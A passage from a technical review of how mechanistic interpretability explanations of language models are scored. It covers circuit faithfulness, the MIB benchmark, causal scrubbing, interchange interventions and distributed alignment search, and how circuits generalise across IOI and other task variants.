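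The small denominator doesn't fully explain why scores vary between prompts. On prompts where the model responds strongly, the most important edges contribute much more than usual and the minor ones only slightly more. The minor edges therefore account for a larger share of the total on weak prompts, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share. Wu and colleagues call this variation "largely benign" and say that an overall score should penalise a circuit less for poor results on prompts with a weak response.

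They make a good case that a score of several thousand percent doesn't show that the circuit has failed badly, but it is less clear that such a score is harmless for prediction. If the model prefers "Mary" by 0.1 and the circuit prefers "John" by 0.1, the raw gap is tiny but the answers differ. Discounting such prompts would hide the cases in which someone using the circuit would predict the wrong answer. Their explanation also doesn't cover moderate errors. A circuit that recovers 150% on one strong prompt and 50% on another has a real defect, which the average of 100% hides.

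In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, the hand-built IOI circuit has a normalised faithfulness of 0.956, even though it fails to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors. How often a circuit reproduces the model's errors varies with the task and the ablation. An automatically discovered docstring circuit, tested with mean ablation, reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

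### A benchmark with the choices fixed

One response to all these options is to standardise them. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides four tasks, including IOI and two-digit arithmetic, and models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It pairs every prompt with a fixed counterfactual and scores every circuit with the same ablation (activations from that counterfactual), the same measure (logit difference) and the normalised formula. Researchers submit circuits for scoring on a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

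The benchmark also deals with circuit size. A large enough circuit is always faithful, since the full model matches itself, so Mueller and colleagues score a search method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They plot faithfulness against size and compute two areas:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. It rewards circuits that do well on the task, even those that outperform the full model.
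- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. It penalises overshooting as well as undershooting, and 0 is best.

CMD is the relevant metric for predicting a model's behaviour, because a circuit that outperforms the model on the task also misdescribes the model. To compare circuits of heads or neurons with circuits of edges, the benchmark counts each head or neuron as all of its outgoing edges.

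The areas give most of their weight to large circuits, because nine-tenths of the range lies above 10% of the edges. But a person could hope to understand only the small circuits. If two search methods agreed from 2% of the edges upwards, but below that one found perfect circuits and the other found circuits that recovered nothing, their CMD scores would differ by only about 0.01. Several of the best methods have nearly equal scores, between 0.02 and 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small.

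Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known IOI circuit so they could measure how well each method finds the right edges. The table compares this edge recovery, given as an AUC, with CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's importance from gradients, and exact edge patching measures it by replacing one edge at a time.

| How the method finds circuits | CMD in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
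|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactuals | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution patching, optimal constants | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Exact edge patching, counterfactuals | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Searching with counterfactuals gives by far the best CMD, as Mueller and colleagues expected, since the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactuals. But searching with averages or optimal constants recovers slightly more of the known circuit. Exact edge patching has the best CMD in the table and the worst recovery, though the team ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. The CMD and recovery scores come from different networks, so they can't show that CMD ranks circuits wrongly within either one. But they suggest that a good CMD score comes partly from using the same kind of ablation in the search and the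 test.

The benchmark makes scores comparable, which they weren't before, and later work has built on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which particularly successful entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable. But the benchmark's fixed choices of counterfactual and measure aren't necessarily right, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that both define the task. If the counterfactual for an IOI prompt swaps a name for a random one, the circuit has to favour the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. As long as m is an average over prompts, overshoots and undershoots can still cancel.

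*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports the results of several ablations side by side because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* provides the most direct evidence on ranking. It reports misranking both in pairs of circuits built with controlled edits and in pairs that four automatic search methods found on benchmark networks, even when both circuits came from the same method. The search results cover thirty runs per task with different random seeds. With the circuits and their true order held fixed, changing the ablation used for scoring changed how often misranking occurred and how severe it was.

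## Causal scrubbing and interchange tests: scoring a hypothesis about the algorithm

Wang and colleagues also described what the heads in the IOI circuit do, but their 87% score tests only the list of heads, so it would have been the same if every description were wrong. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions test the descriptions as well, by swapping activations between prompts. If a head's activation records only whether a name has occurred before, replacing it with the head's activation from another prompt should not change the model's behaviour when both prompts repeat a name. If the replacement comes from a prompt without a repeat, the rest of the model should behave as if no name had been repeated. Causal scrubbing makes the swaps that should leave behaviour unchanged, while interchange interventions also make swaps that should change the answer in a particular way.

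### Causal scrubbing, step by step

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced the method. The researcher draws the network as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges pass values between them. This graph includes the comparison with the correct label, so its output is the loss. The researcher then draws a simpler graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can name, such as "are there as many open parentheses as closed ones?" A correspondence matches each node of the interpretation to its own node in the network, and every edge in the interpretation must also exist between the matched nodes.

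The correspondence implies only that if two inputs give the same value at a node of the interpretation, their activations at the matching network node are interchangeable. It doesn't translate those activations into meanings. Under the hypothesis, network nodes without a match don't matter.

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its label will be used to score the result.
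2. Look at each node that feeds into the output. If the interpretation has a matching node, draw a new input that has the same value there as the reference input.
3. For the unmatched nodes that feed into the output, draw one random input and use the activations it produces.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference for its node, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into that node, until reaching the network's input.
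5. Compute the output from all these pieces and record the loss. Repeat for many reference inputs and take the average.

All unmatched nodes in step 3 share one random input because otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher drew an attention layer as one node or eight.

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should barely change. The score has the same form as loss recovered for SAEs but a different baseline:

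loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_shuffled is the loss when the model's outputs are paired with labels at random.

### A run by hand

Suppose a network computes the XOR of two binary inputs using two nodes. Node P outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, node Q outputs 1 if both are, and the network outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. The labels are also XOR, the four possible inputs are equally common, and the loss is the absolute error. The original loss is then 0, and the loss with shuffled labels is 0.5.

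Under the correct hypothesis, if the reference input is 10, P can come from any input with at least one 1, such as 11, and Q can come from any input except 11, such as 00. P is then 1 and Q is 0, so the output is 1, which matches the label for 10. Every other permitted draw also gives the right answer, for this reference input and the other three, so the hypothesis scores 100%.

Now suppose someone describes Q correctly but believes that P copies the first bit. P can now come from any input with the same first bit as the reference:

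| Reference input | Label | P may come from | Q may come from | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00, 01 | 00, 01, 10 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 00, 01 | 00, 01, 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10, 11 | 00, 01, 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 10, 11 | 11 | 0 |

The average error is 0.25, so the score is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 50%. The two hypotheses would get the same faithfulness score, because both specify the circuit containing P and Q.

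### Parentheses and induction heads

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small network which it had already studied by hand, a three-layer transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A sequence is balanced if it has as many open as closed parentheses and the nesting depth never becomes negative. In the team's explanation, two attention heads (the "count heads" below) check for equal numbers and for an open parenthesis at the start, and a third (the "nesting head") checks the depth. The original network's loss was 0.0003, and its loss with shuffled labels was 4.30.

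| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Count heads check only for equal numbers; nesting head checks depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| Count heads also check for an open parenthesis at the start | 0.30 | 93% |
| The 93% version, plus where the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The 93% version, plus how the nesting head reads each position | 0.68 | 84% |
| The 93% version with both additions | 1.22 | 72% |

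The first hypothesis misdescribes two of the three heads and still scores 88%, so no one could have detected the error from the score alone. The scores fall as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because more detail permits more swaps. The most detailed version combines pieces of up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so small errors add up.

The baseline also makes the percentages look better than they are, so 72% clearly doesn't mean that the team had explained 72% of what the network does. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.573. By the same formula, it would "recover" 87% of the loss, more than the full explanation does. The comparison is a little unfair, since the scrubbed network is very confident and each mistake adds a lot to its loss. It still classifies 82% of sequences correctly,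 compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

The second experiment, reported in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, they help the model predict B when A appears again. In the usual explanation, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. The induction head's query is the current token, its keys are these marks, and its value, the information it copies, is the token at the position it attends to.

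Here the baseline was the loss when the induction heads' outputs came from another text. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the score is the share of that 0.053 that a hypothesis restores. Restricting only the values to their supposed source restored 90%, restricting only the keys 79%, and restricting only the queries 51%. All three restrictions together restored 35%. The researchers then refined the explanation:

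| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Usual explanation | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their typical attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run without any restriction | 91% |
| Last three tokens, with three first-layer heads treated as always attending to the current token | 86% |

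The researchers preferred the version of the hypothesis that scored 86% to the one that scored 91%, because the lower-scoring version makes more specific claims about the first layer. The score alone could not justify this choice, because it measures accuracy but not detail.

These hypotheses also specify less than the ones about parentheses. Every node in the interpretation passes on whatever it receives, so the experiments are closer to a very fine-grained circuit test. They tested which paths through the network carry the information, not what each part computes.

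Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later applied causal scrubbing to that circuit, leaving all the MLP layers unscrubbed in one experiment. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, describes the results as mediocre.

The researchers became less sure how to read the scores. A few months after publication, one of them wrote of such numbers, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and said that only something like 95% would have made the explanations seem basically right. In a later review, Shlegeris still called the metric the most reasonable one by a wide margin. He thought few people had adopted it partly because it makes explanations look bad, and he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another commenter replied that the method had been used with decent success on tiny models, including ones that do modular arithmetic,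 where the published explanation held up quite well.

### False hypotheses that pass

The score is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, just as they can in circuit faithfulness. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 post, gives a simple case. The task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing then replaces that number with one from a random list:

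- Half the time the replacement is the same, and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1, which cancels the mistake, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time −1 becomes +1, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2. The loss with shuffled labels is 6, so the false hypothesis scores (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%. This can happen only because the model makes mistakes that a swap can accidentally correct, so the post advises caution with models that do badly on a task.

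The same can happen in language models. Redwood Research points out that the negative name movers in the IOI circuit hurt performance only on prompts where copying the name is correct. A hypothesis that leaves them out removes this harm, and the improvement can hide the fact that the hypothesis also leaves out something useful.

Splitting up related signals can have a similar effect. In one version of the parentheses hypothesis, the nesting head's input at each position came from a single sequence, and the score was 77%. Drawing different components of that input from separate sequences raised the score to 84%, although this made the hypothesis more specific and should have made it harder to satisfy. The input sometimes carried a misleading signal that a sequence was unbalanced, and mixing several sequences diluted that signal. The team considered the gain unjustified.

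Redwood's researchers also constructed a game in which a false hypothesis scores far better than the model itself. The model must guess an unpredictable bit or decline to answer. In easy mode it gains 2 points for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard mode it would gain 10 for a correct guess and lose 20 for a wrong one, so it declines and scores 0. It averages 0.25 points over both modes. The false hypothesis is that the model outputs the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing under this hypothesis therefore uses the correct answer to choose substitute inputs. For a hard question whose answer is 1, it can substitute any input on which the model supposedly outputs 1. Half of these are easy questions on which the model did guess 1, so the scrubbed model answers half of the hard questions, always correctly, and averages about 2.6 points.

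Looking at individual inputs instead of the average would expose the cancellation in the adding example, as would comparing the scrubbed output with the original model's output. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* asked why causal scrubbing doesn't compare the two outputs. One of Redwood's researchers replied that part of a model's output is noise, and an explanation of why the model performs well shouldn't have to reproduce it. The commenter objected that a mechanism with no effect on average performance on one dataset may have a large effect on another. The objection seems right for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

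An alternative raised in the same discussion is to replace random swaps with the worst swaps a hypothesis permits. In the adding example, that means always replacing the last number with +1. The error is then 2 when the true number is +1 and 4 when it is −1, which averages 3, so the score falls to 75%. Redwood itself suggested letting an adversary add distinctions to the hypothesis and seeing whether the score changes. That wouldn't help here, because random swaps leave the average error at 2 however finely the adversary divides up the inputs.

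Other false hypotheses pass because the dataset lacks examples that would disprove them. If two features always occur together, as doctors and men did in the translation example, they divide the dataset into the same groups and permit the same swaps, so causal scrubbing can't show which one the network detects. Very specific claims are also hard to test. If a hypothesis concerns texts with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others, the dataset may contain only one such text, and the only permitted swap then replaces it with itself.

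A hypothesis can also be too coarse to fail. The hypothesis "the whole network computes whether the sequence is balanced" permits only swaps between sequences that get the same label, so it scores 100% without explaining how the network does this. Similarly, "this part sorts a list" passes whether the part uses quicksort or mergesort. A hypothesis that describes the steps of quicksort in separate nodes can be refuted if the network uses mergesort, so more detail makes for a better test. A coarse hypothesis covers every mechanism that gives the same results on the test set, including ones that behave very differently on other inputs.

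### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing never runs the hypothesised algorithm to see what answer it would give after a swap. Interchange interventions do, by making the same change to the network and to the algorithm:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network on the source input and save the activation that supposedly holds some variable of the algorithm.
3. Run the network on the base input with the saved activation in place of its own.
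4. Run the algorithm on the base input, with the variable set to the value it has on the source input.
5. Check whether the two answers match.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which they do:

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, h ← h(s)) = A(b, v ← v(s))) / (number of pairs)

N is the network's answer, A the algorithm's answer, b the base input, s the source input, h the activation and v the variable.

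In the XOR network, swapping P from source 01 into base 00 changes P to 1 and leaves Q at 0, so the network outputs 1. The hypothesis that P computes "at least one input is 1" also predicts 1, but the hypothesis that P copies the first bit predicts 0. Over all 16 pairs, the correct hypothesis has an IIA of 100%. The false one fails only on the 3 pairs where the source is 01 and the base isn't 11, so its IIA is 81%, though it scored 50% under causal scrubbing. The two scales are not comparable, and an IIA of 80% can be quite poor.

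Interchange interventions are part of causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on one has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the other. Researchers originally had to choose the mapping themselves. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because someone who tests the wrong mappings can miss a structure that exists.

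### Distributed alignment search

The right mapping may link a variable to a combination of neurons rather than to a single neuron. Suppose a network stores two variables, p and q, in two neurons, with p + q in the first and p − q in the second. On the base input p is 0 and q is 1, so the neurons hold (1, −1). On the source input p is 1 and q is 0, so they hold (1, 1). A researcher wants to give p its source value without changing q. Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, because it holds 1 on both inputs. Swapping the second changes both variables. But the average of the two neurons is always p, so the researcher can swap that average and leave the difference between the neurons unchanged. The neurons then hold (2, 0), which means that p and q are both 1.

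Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, finds such combinations automatically. It applies a function φ, called the alignment map, to the activation vector h, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between the source and base inputs, and applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation before the network continues. In standard DAS, φ is a rotation. Training adjusts φ, but not the network, so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

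This makes the search much more powerful, but the score now depends on a map that was trained to raise it. A high IIA could mean that the network represents the variable, or only that the map was flexible enough to make it look that way.

### A perfect score on an untrained network

The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the layers after the swap can produce every possible output.

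If every input has its own activation, the activation contains everything about the input, including the value of any variable that an algorithm would compute from it. A flexible enough map can isolate that value so that it can be swapped, then send the result to an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to provide enough distinct activations.

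Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They repeated the original DAS experiments on a task called hierarchical equality, in which a small network takes two pairs of objects and classifies whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. With nonlinear maps, they got an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights. The original study had found that the first layer was easier to align with the algorithm than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

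The next experiments used IOI and the Pythia family of language models. With flexible maps, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing about names or sentences. Flexible maps also aligned the IOI algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Predictions of these models' answers based on the algorithm would fail despite the perfect score.

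More encouragingly, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect IIA as training progressed. The complexity of the map therefore gives some information about what the model has learned, even when the score doesn't. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. Allowing non-linear maps may lead a researcher to find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement.

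### Are linear maps safe?

How well the linear restriction works depends partly on how often networks store variables nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that some concepts are nonlinear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear "onion" representations, and a disputed case in a model trained on the board game Othello. It also reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although some features need several linear dimensions. If that holds, the restriction excludes little in the models people most want to explain. But most searches have used linear maps, so the absence of examples is weak evidence.

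Linear maps can also link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesised variable. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens and finds it in experiments with some kinds of linear map. In one of its tasks, the resulting pathway let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although in English that depends on the subject's number. On harder tasks, pure rotations fail to recover meaningful representations at all. The paper still advises using more expressive maps when simple methods fail, and checking carefully whether the pathways they find are spurious.

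As with the untrained Pythia models, a researcher can run the same search, with the same kind of map, on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy also reaches 100%, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned in training. This control would rule out the worst cases but wouldn't catch every spurious match, since a trained network has many real features that a map could link together.

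*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formally separates the question of whether a network matches an algorithm from the question of where in the network the algorithm's variables are. The two can agree under all corresponding interventions without anyone knowing which part of the network represents which variable. Locating the variables also requires assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables. This matters to someone who wants to edit one variable without disturbing the others.

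### What a high score supports

Suppose a researcher trains a DAS rotation on IOI prompts from one template and finds a direction in GPT-2 small with an IIA of 95% for "this name has occurred before". If the researcher measured this on prompts that weren't used to train the rotation, then swapping the direction between further pairs of prompts from that template should change the model's answer as the algorithm predicts about 95% of the time. A high causal-scrubbing score supports a similar prediction about average loss when the permitted swaps are drawn from the same dataset.

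Neither score shows that the algorithm is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues found perfect implementations of two rival algorithms in their small networks. The scores also don't show what happens when the prompt is reworded. Huang and colleagues found that some representations with high IIA were poor at predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

A low score can be stronger evidence than a high one. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers describes scrubbing as a way to compute a demanding prediction from a hypothesis. A true hypothesis shouldn't make false predictions, so a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis. A successful one is weaker evidence because false hypotheses can also make true predictions. This argument works best for very low scores, because causal scrubbing swaps activations only between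 inputs with exactly the same value and so can't express the claim that a component approximately represents something like the proportion of open parentheses. Researchers still accept hypotheses that score below 100%, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this is inconsistent with requiring exact matches. For DAS, a low IIA may also mean that the search failed or that a rotation was too simple a map.

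## Circuits tested on inputs they were not found on

Researchers usually score a circuit on prompts much like those they used to find it, so the score is weak evidence of how the circuit performs on other inputs. They can start to test it more broadly, even within the original task, by looking for the ordinary prompts on which it does worst.

### The worst prompts in the original task

To find such prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits. Two of them, the IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, are in GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model continues "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The third is the docstring circuit.

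For each task, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts. They ran the circuit on all one million combinations, giving every connection outside the circuit its value on the replacement prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, and looked at the highest values as well as the average. In the original studies, each replacement prompt closely resembled its paired prompt, and for IOI only the names differed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed the prompts freely, so the place and the object could differ too. They argue that this is fair because the explanation of the IOI circuit gives places and objects no role. They also ran a version with the original matching.

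| Circuit | Replacement prompts | Average KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The worst IOI prompt has Tiffany and Sean going to a house, where Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model strongly predicts "Tiffany". The circuit's top prediction is "them", and its divergence of 14.64 means it gives "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million.

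Much of this comes from the replacement prompts, since the average IOI divergence falls from 5.15 to 0.59 when they match. In Li and Janson's terms, the mismatched prompts arguably spoof the model by giving it a second place and object. The matched results are therefore safer evidence, but they still include bad failures. In the ten worst matched IOI pairs the paper lists, the circuit's first choice is always the giver's name, which the circuit is supposed to rule out. Using the circuit to predict the model would give the wrong answer on all ten. All ten prompts also say that the two people "had a lot of fun", so that phrase in the template may be responsible.

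The researchers suspected a different pattern, in which parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears. When prompts are mixed freely, six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same prompt, about Erica and Justin. A breakdown by object also shows especially poor results for kisses and necklaces, along with some unromantic objects. Nobody has yet traced the failures to particular components.

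A large divergence doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In the ten worst greater-than pairs with free mixing, the circuit's first choice matches the model's. According to the researchers, these pairs diverge most because a year such as 1694 allows only five answers, while a replacement year ending in 01 allows nearly every two-digit number. The ablated connections therefore spread the circuit's probability over numbers that the model excludes.

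They also calculated how many samples are needed to put an upper bound on bad cases. To bound the 99th percentile, a researcher draws n independent values, sorts them from lowest to highest, and takes the one at rank 0.995n (rounded up), which leaves a small margin. This value is too low only if at least 0.995n of the samples fall below the true 99th percentile, and each sample does so with probability 0.99. By the binomial distribution, the chance that the bound holds reaches 95% at 1,049 samples. No number of samples can bound the maximum this way. The guarantee also covers only the set of prompts the researcher sampled from, and the IOI prompts here mention only eight different objects.

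### The same task in different words

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests circuits on 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (the prompt lists which item is in which box, then asks what one box contains). The IOI variants change the order of the names, put the sentence in the passive, add a third person, or replace the names with labels such as "Person X". The researchers searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant, kept 5% of the model's connections, and scored the circuit on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and from others. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though not every model was good enough at every task.

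These are some of the normalised faithfulness scores for IOI in GPT-2 small. Bold marks a circuit tested on its own variant.

| Circuit found on | Answer named first | Answer named second | Passive | Three people | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer named first | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Answer named second | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | **0.52** | 0.36 | 0.58 |
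| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | **0.56** | 0.61 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 | **0.83** |

To decide whether a circuit transfers from variant i to variant j, the researchers compare scores within a column:

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f is faithfulness, C_i is the circuit found on variant i, and D_j is the set of test prompts from variant j. A positive Δ means that C_i is less faithful on D_j than C_j is. On prompts that name the answer first, the circuit found on passive prompts scores 0.35 and the circuit found on answer-first prompts scores 0.59, so Δ is 0.24. On passive prompts, the same two circuits score 0.52 and 0.49, so Δ is only 0.03.

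Comparing along a row instead shows how much a circuit loses away from its own variant, and the two figures can differ. For entity binding in Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scores 0.80 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the last box. That is a loss of 0.53. The native circuit for the last box scores 0.93, so Δ is 0.66. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's own score, but its full table shows that it belongs to the other circuit.)

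The researchers count a transfer as failed only if Δ is larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts, typically about 0.06. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and seven in neither. Replacing names with letters made transfer fail in both directions in all three models.

The count of successes includes some poor transfers, because Δ is negative whenever the imported circuit scores higher than the native one, even if its score is far too high. In Qwen2.5, on prompts with two boxes, the circuit found on eight-box prompts scores 1.98 and the native circuit scores 1.11. Δ is −0.87, so this counts as a successful transfer, although the imported circuit describes the model much less accurately.

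*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a score that avoids this problem. The score, normalised deviation faithfulness, is 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1). It always lies between 0 and 1 and, like the circuit-model distance, penalises overshooting. For the two averages above, it is 0.89 for the native circuit and 0.02 for the imported one.

Some of the failures, however, may be due more to the search than to differences in how the model handles the variants. The circuit found on prompts that name the answer second scores 0.85 on passives, while the circuit found on passives scores only 0.52. The search on passives therefore missed a better circuit of the same size. A poor circuit found on one variant may fail on another even when the model uses the same mechanism for both.

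The overlap between circuits suggests the same thing. Circuits found on two separate halves of one variant's prompts have a Jaccard similarity (shared connections divided by connections in either circuit) of 0.58. For circuits from different variants, the median is 0.54 when they transfer in both directions, 0.55 when they transfer in only one, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that fail in both. Random circuits have a similarity of about 0.03. The allowance for resampling doesn't cover differences in the circuit search, because it keeps each circuit fixed and varies only the test prompts. The seven pairs are therefore much better evidence of different mechanisms than the 86 one-way transfers.

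The table also shows that a circuit with a higher score on its own prompts can do worse on other wordings. The letters circuit scores 0.83 on its own prompts and averages 0.59 on the other four variants. The three-person circuit scores 0.56 on its own prompts but averages about 0.65 on the others, and all its scores fall between 0.56 and 0.68. Across the five circuits, the rank correlation between the score on a circuit's own prompts and its average on the other variants is ρ = 0.5, but five circuits are too few to estimate this well.

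### Mixed mechanisms and single prompts

Searching on a wider mixture of prompts might produce a more general circuit. The same researchers tried this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding, in equal parts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition and 0.60 on entity binding. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

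The mixed circuit is largely the two single-task circuits combined, although it looks like a more general explanation. About 28% of its connections appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. If a dataset for one task contains two mechanisms, the search can combine them in the same way. The resulting circuit may score well on every kind of prompt in the dataset without showing which mechanism the model will use on a new prompt. With a cruder search method, two of nine task pairs didn't show the effect.

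The researchers therefore propose estimating how much each connection matters on each prompt, clustering prompts with similar patterns, and then finding a circuit for each cluster. For the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method works best where the differences are already obvious.

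Wu and Barez go further and look for a separate circuit for each prompt. This is difficult because a search on one prompt is noisy. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, circuits found on single IOI prompts recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on those prompts, while one circuit found on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of its overall performance. In one case, a search on the prompt itself failed, but searches on paraphrases of it found small circuits that worked on the original.

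Best-of-N sampling builds on this observation. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice, exam-style questions, it found circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections that recovered about 60% of its performance on average. Choosing the best of many candidates for a prompt tends to raise the score on that prompt, so some of this success may be luck. A circuit found on a single prompt also can't be used to predict behaviour on the next one until someone establishes which prompts share it. The paraphrase result is more promising for prediction, because a circuit found on one wording explained the model's behaviour on another.

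### Simplifications fitted to familiar data

Friedman and colleagues simplified individual attention heads rather than reducing the model to a circuit. On deeply nested brackets, one simplified version did worse than the original network and another did slightly better.

The version that did worse keeps only a few directions in the keys and queries, chosen using 1,000 training sequences, while the version that did better moves all the attention to one position and needs no data. The first version also failed on bracket patterns absent from training, even at familiar depths, although the original network handled these patterns almost perfectly. A third simplification, which replaced each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster in the training data, had the same problem. The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and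 lose finer distinctions. The coarse information explains most of the variation in familiar sequences and is often enough to find the right bracket there.

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was no worse on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, possibly because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

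The gap between languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, so a researcher using the simplified version would underestimate how well the copying mechanism works in an unfamiliar language.

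Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that using more varied data to choose the directions might reduce these gaps. Some gaps could remain, because a feature that matters on unfamiliar inputs may still account for little of the variation. The experiments simplify one head at a time in small models, so they don't show how large the errors would be for a whole circuit in a large language model.

### Structure that carries over

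Other results are more encouraging because they suggest that a model often reuses the same parts on new inputs. Nainani and colleagues found that the IOI circuit does better than GPT-2 small on prompts where both names occur twice. They explain that, in the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John". When "Mary" also occurs twice, the circuit can't detect that repetition, so it rules out only John and gives the right answer.

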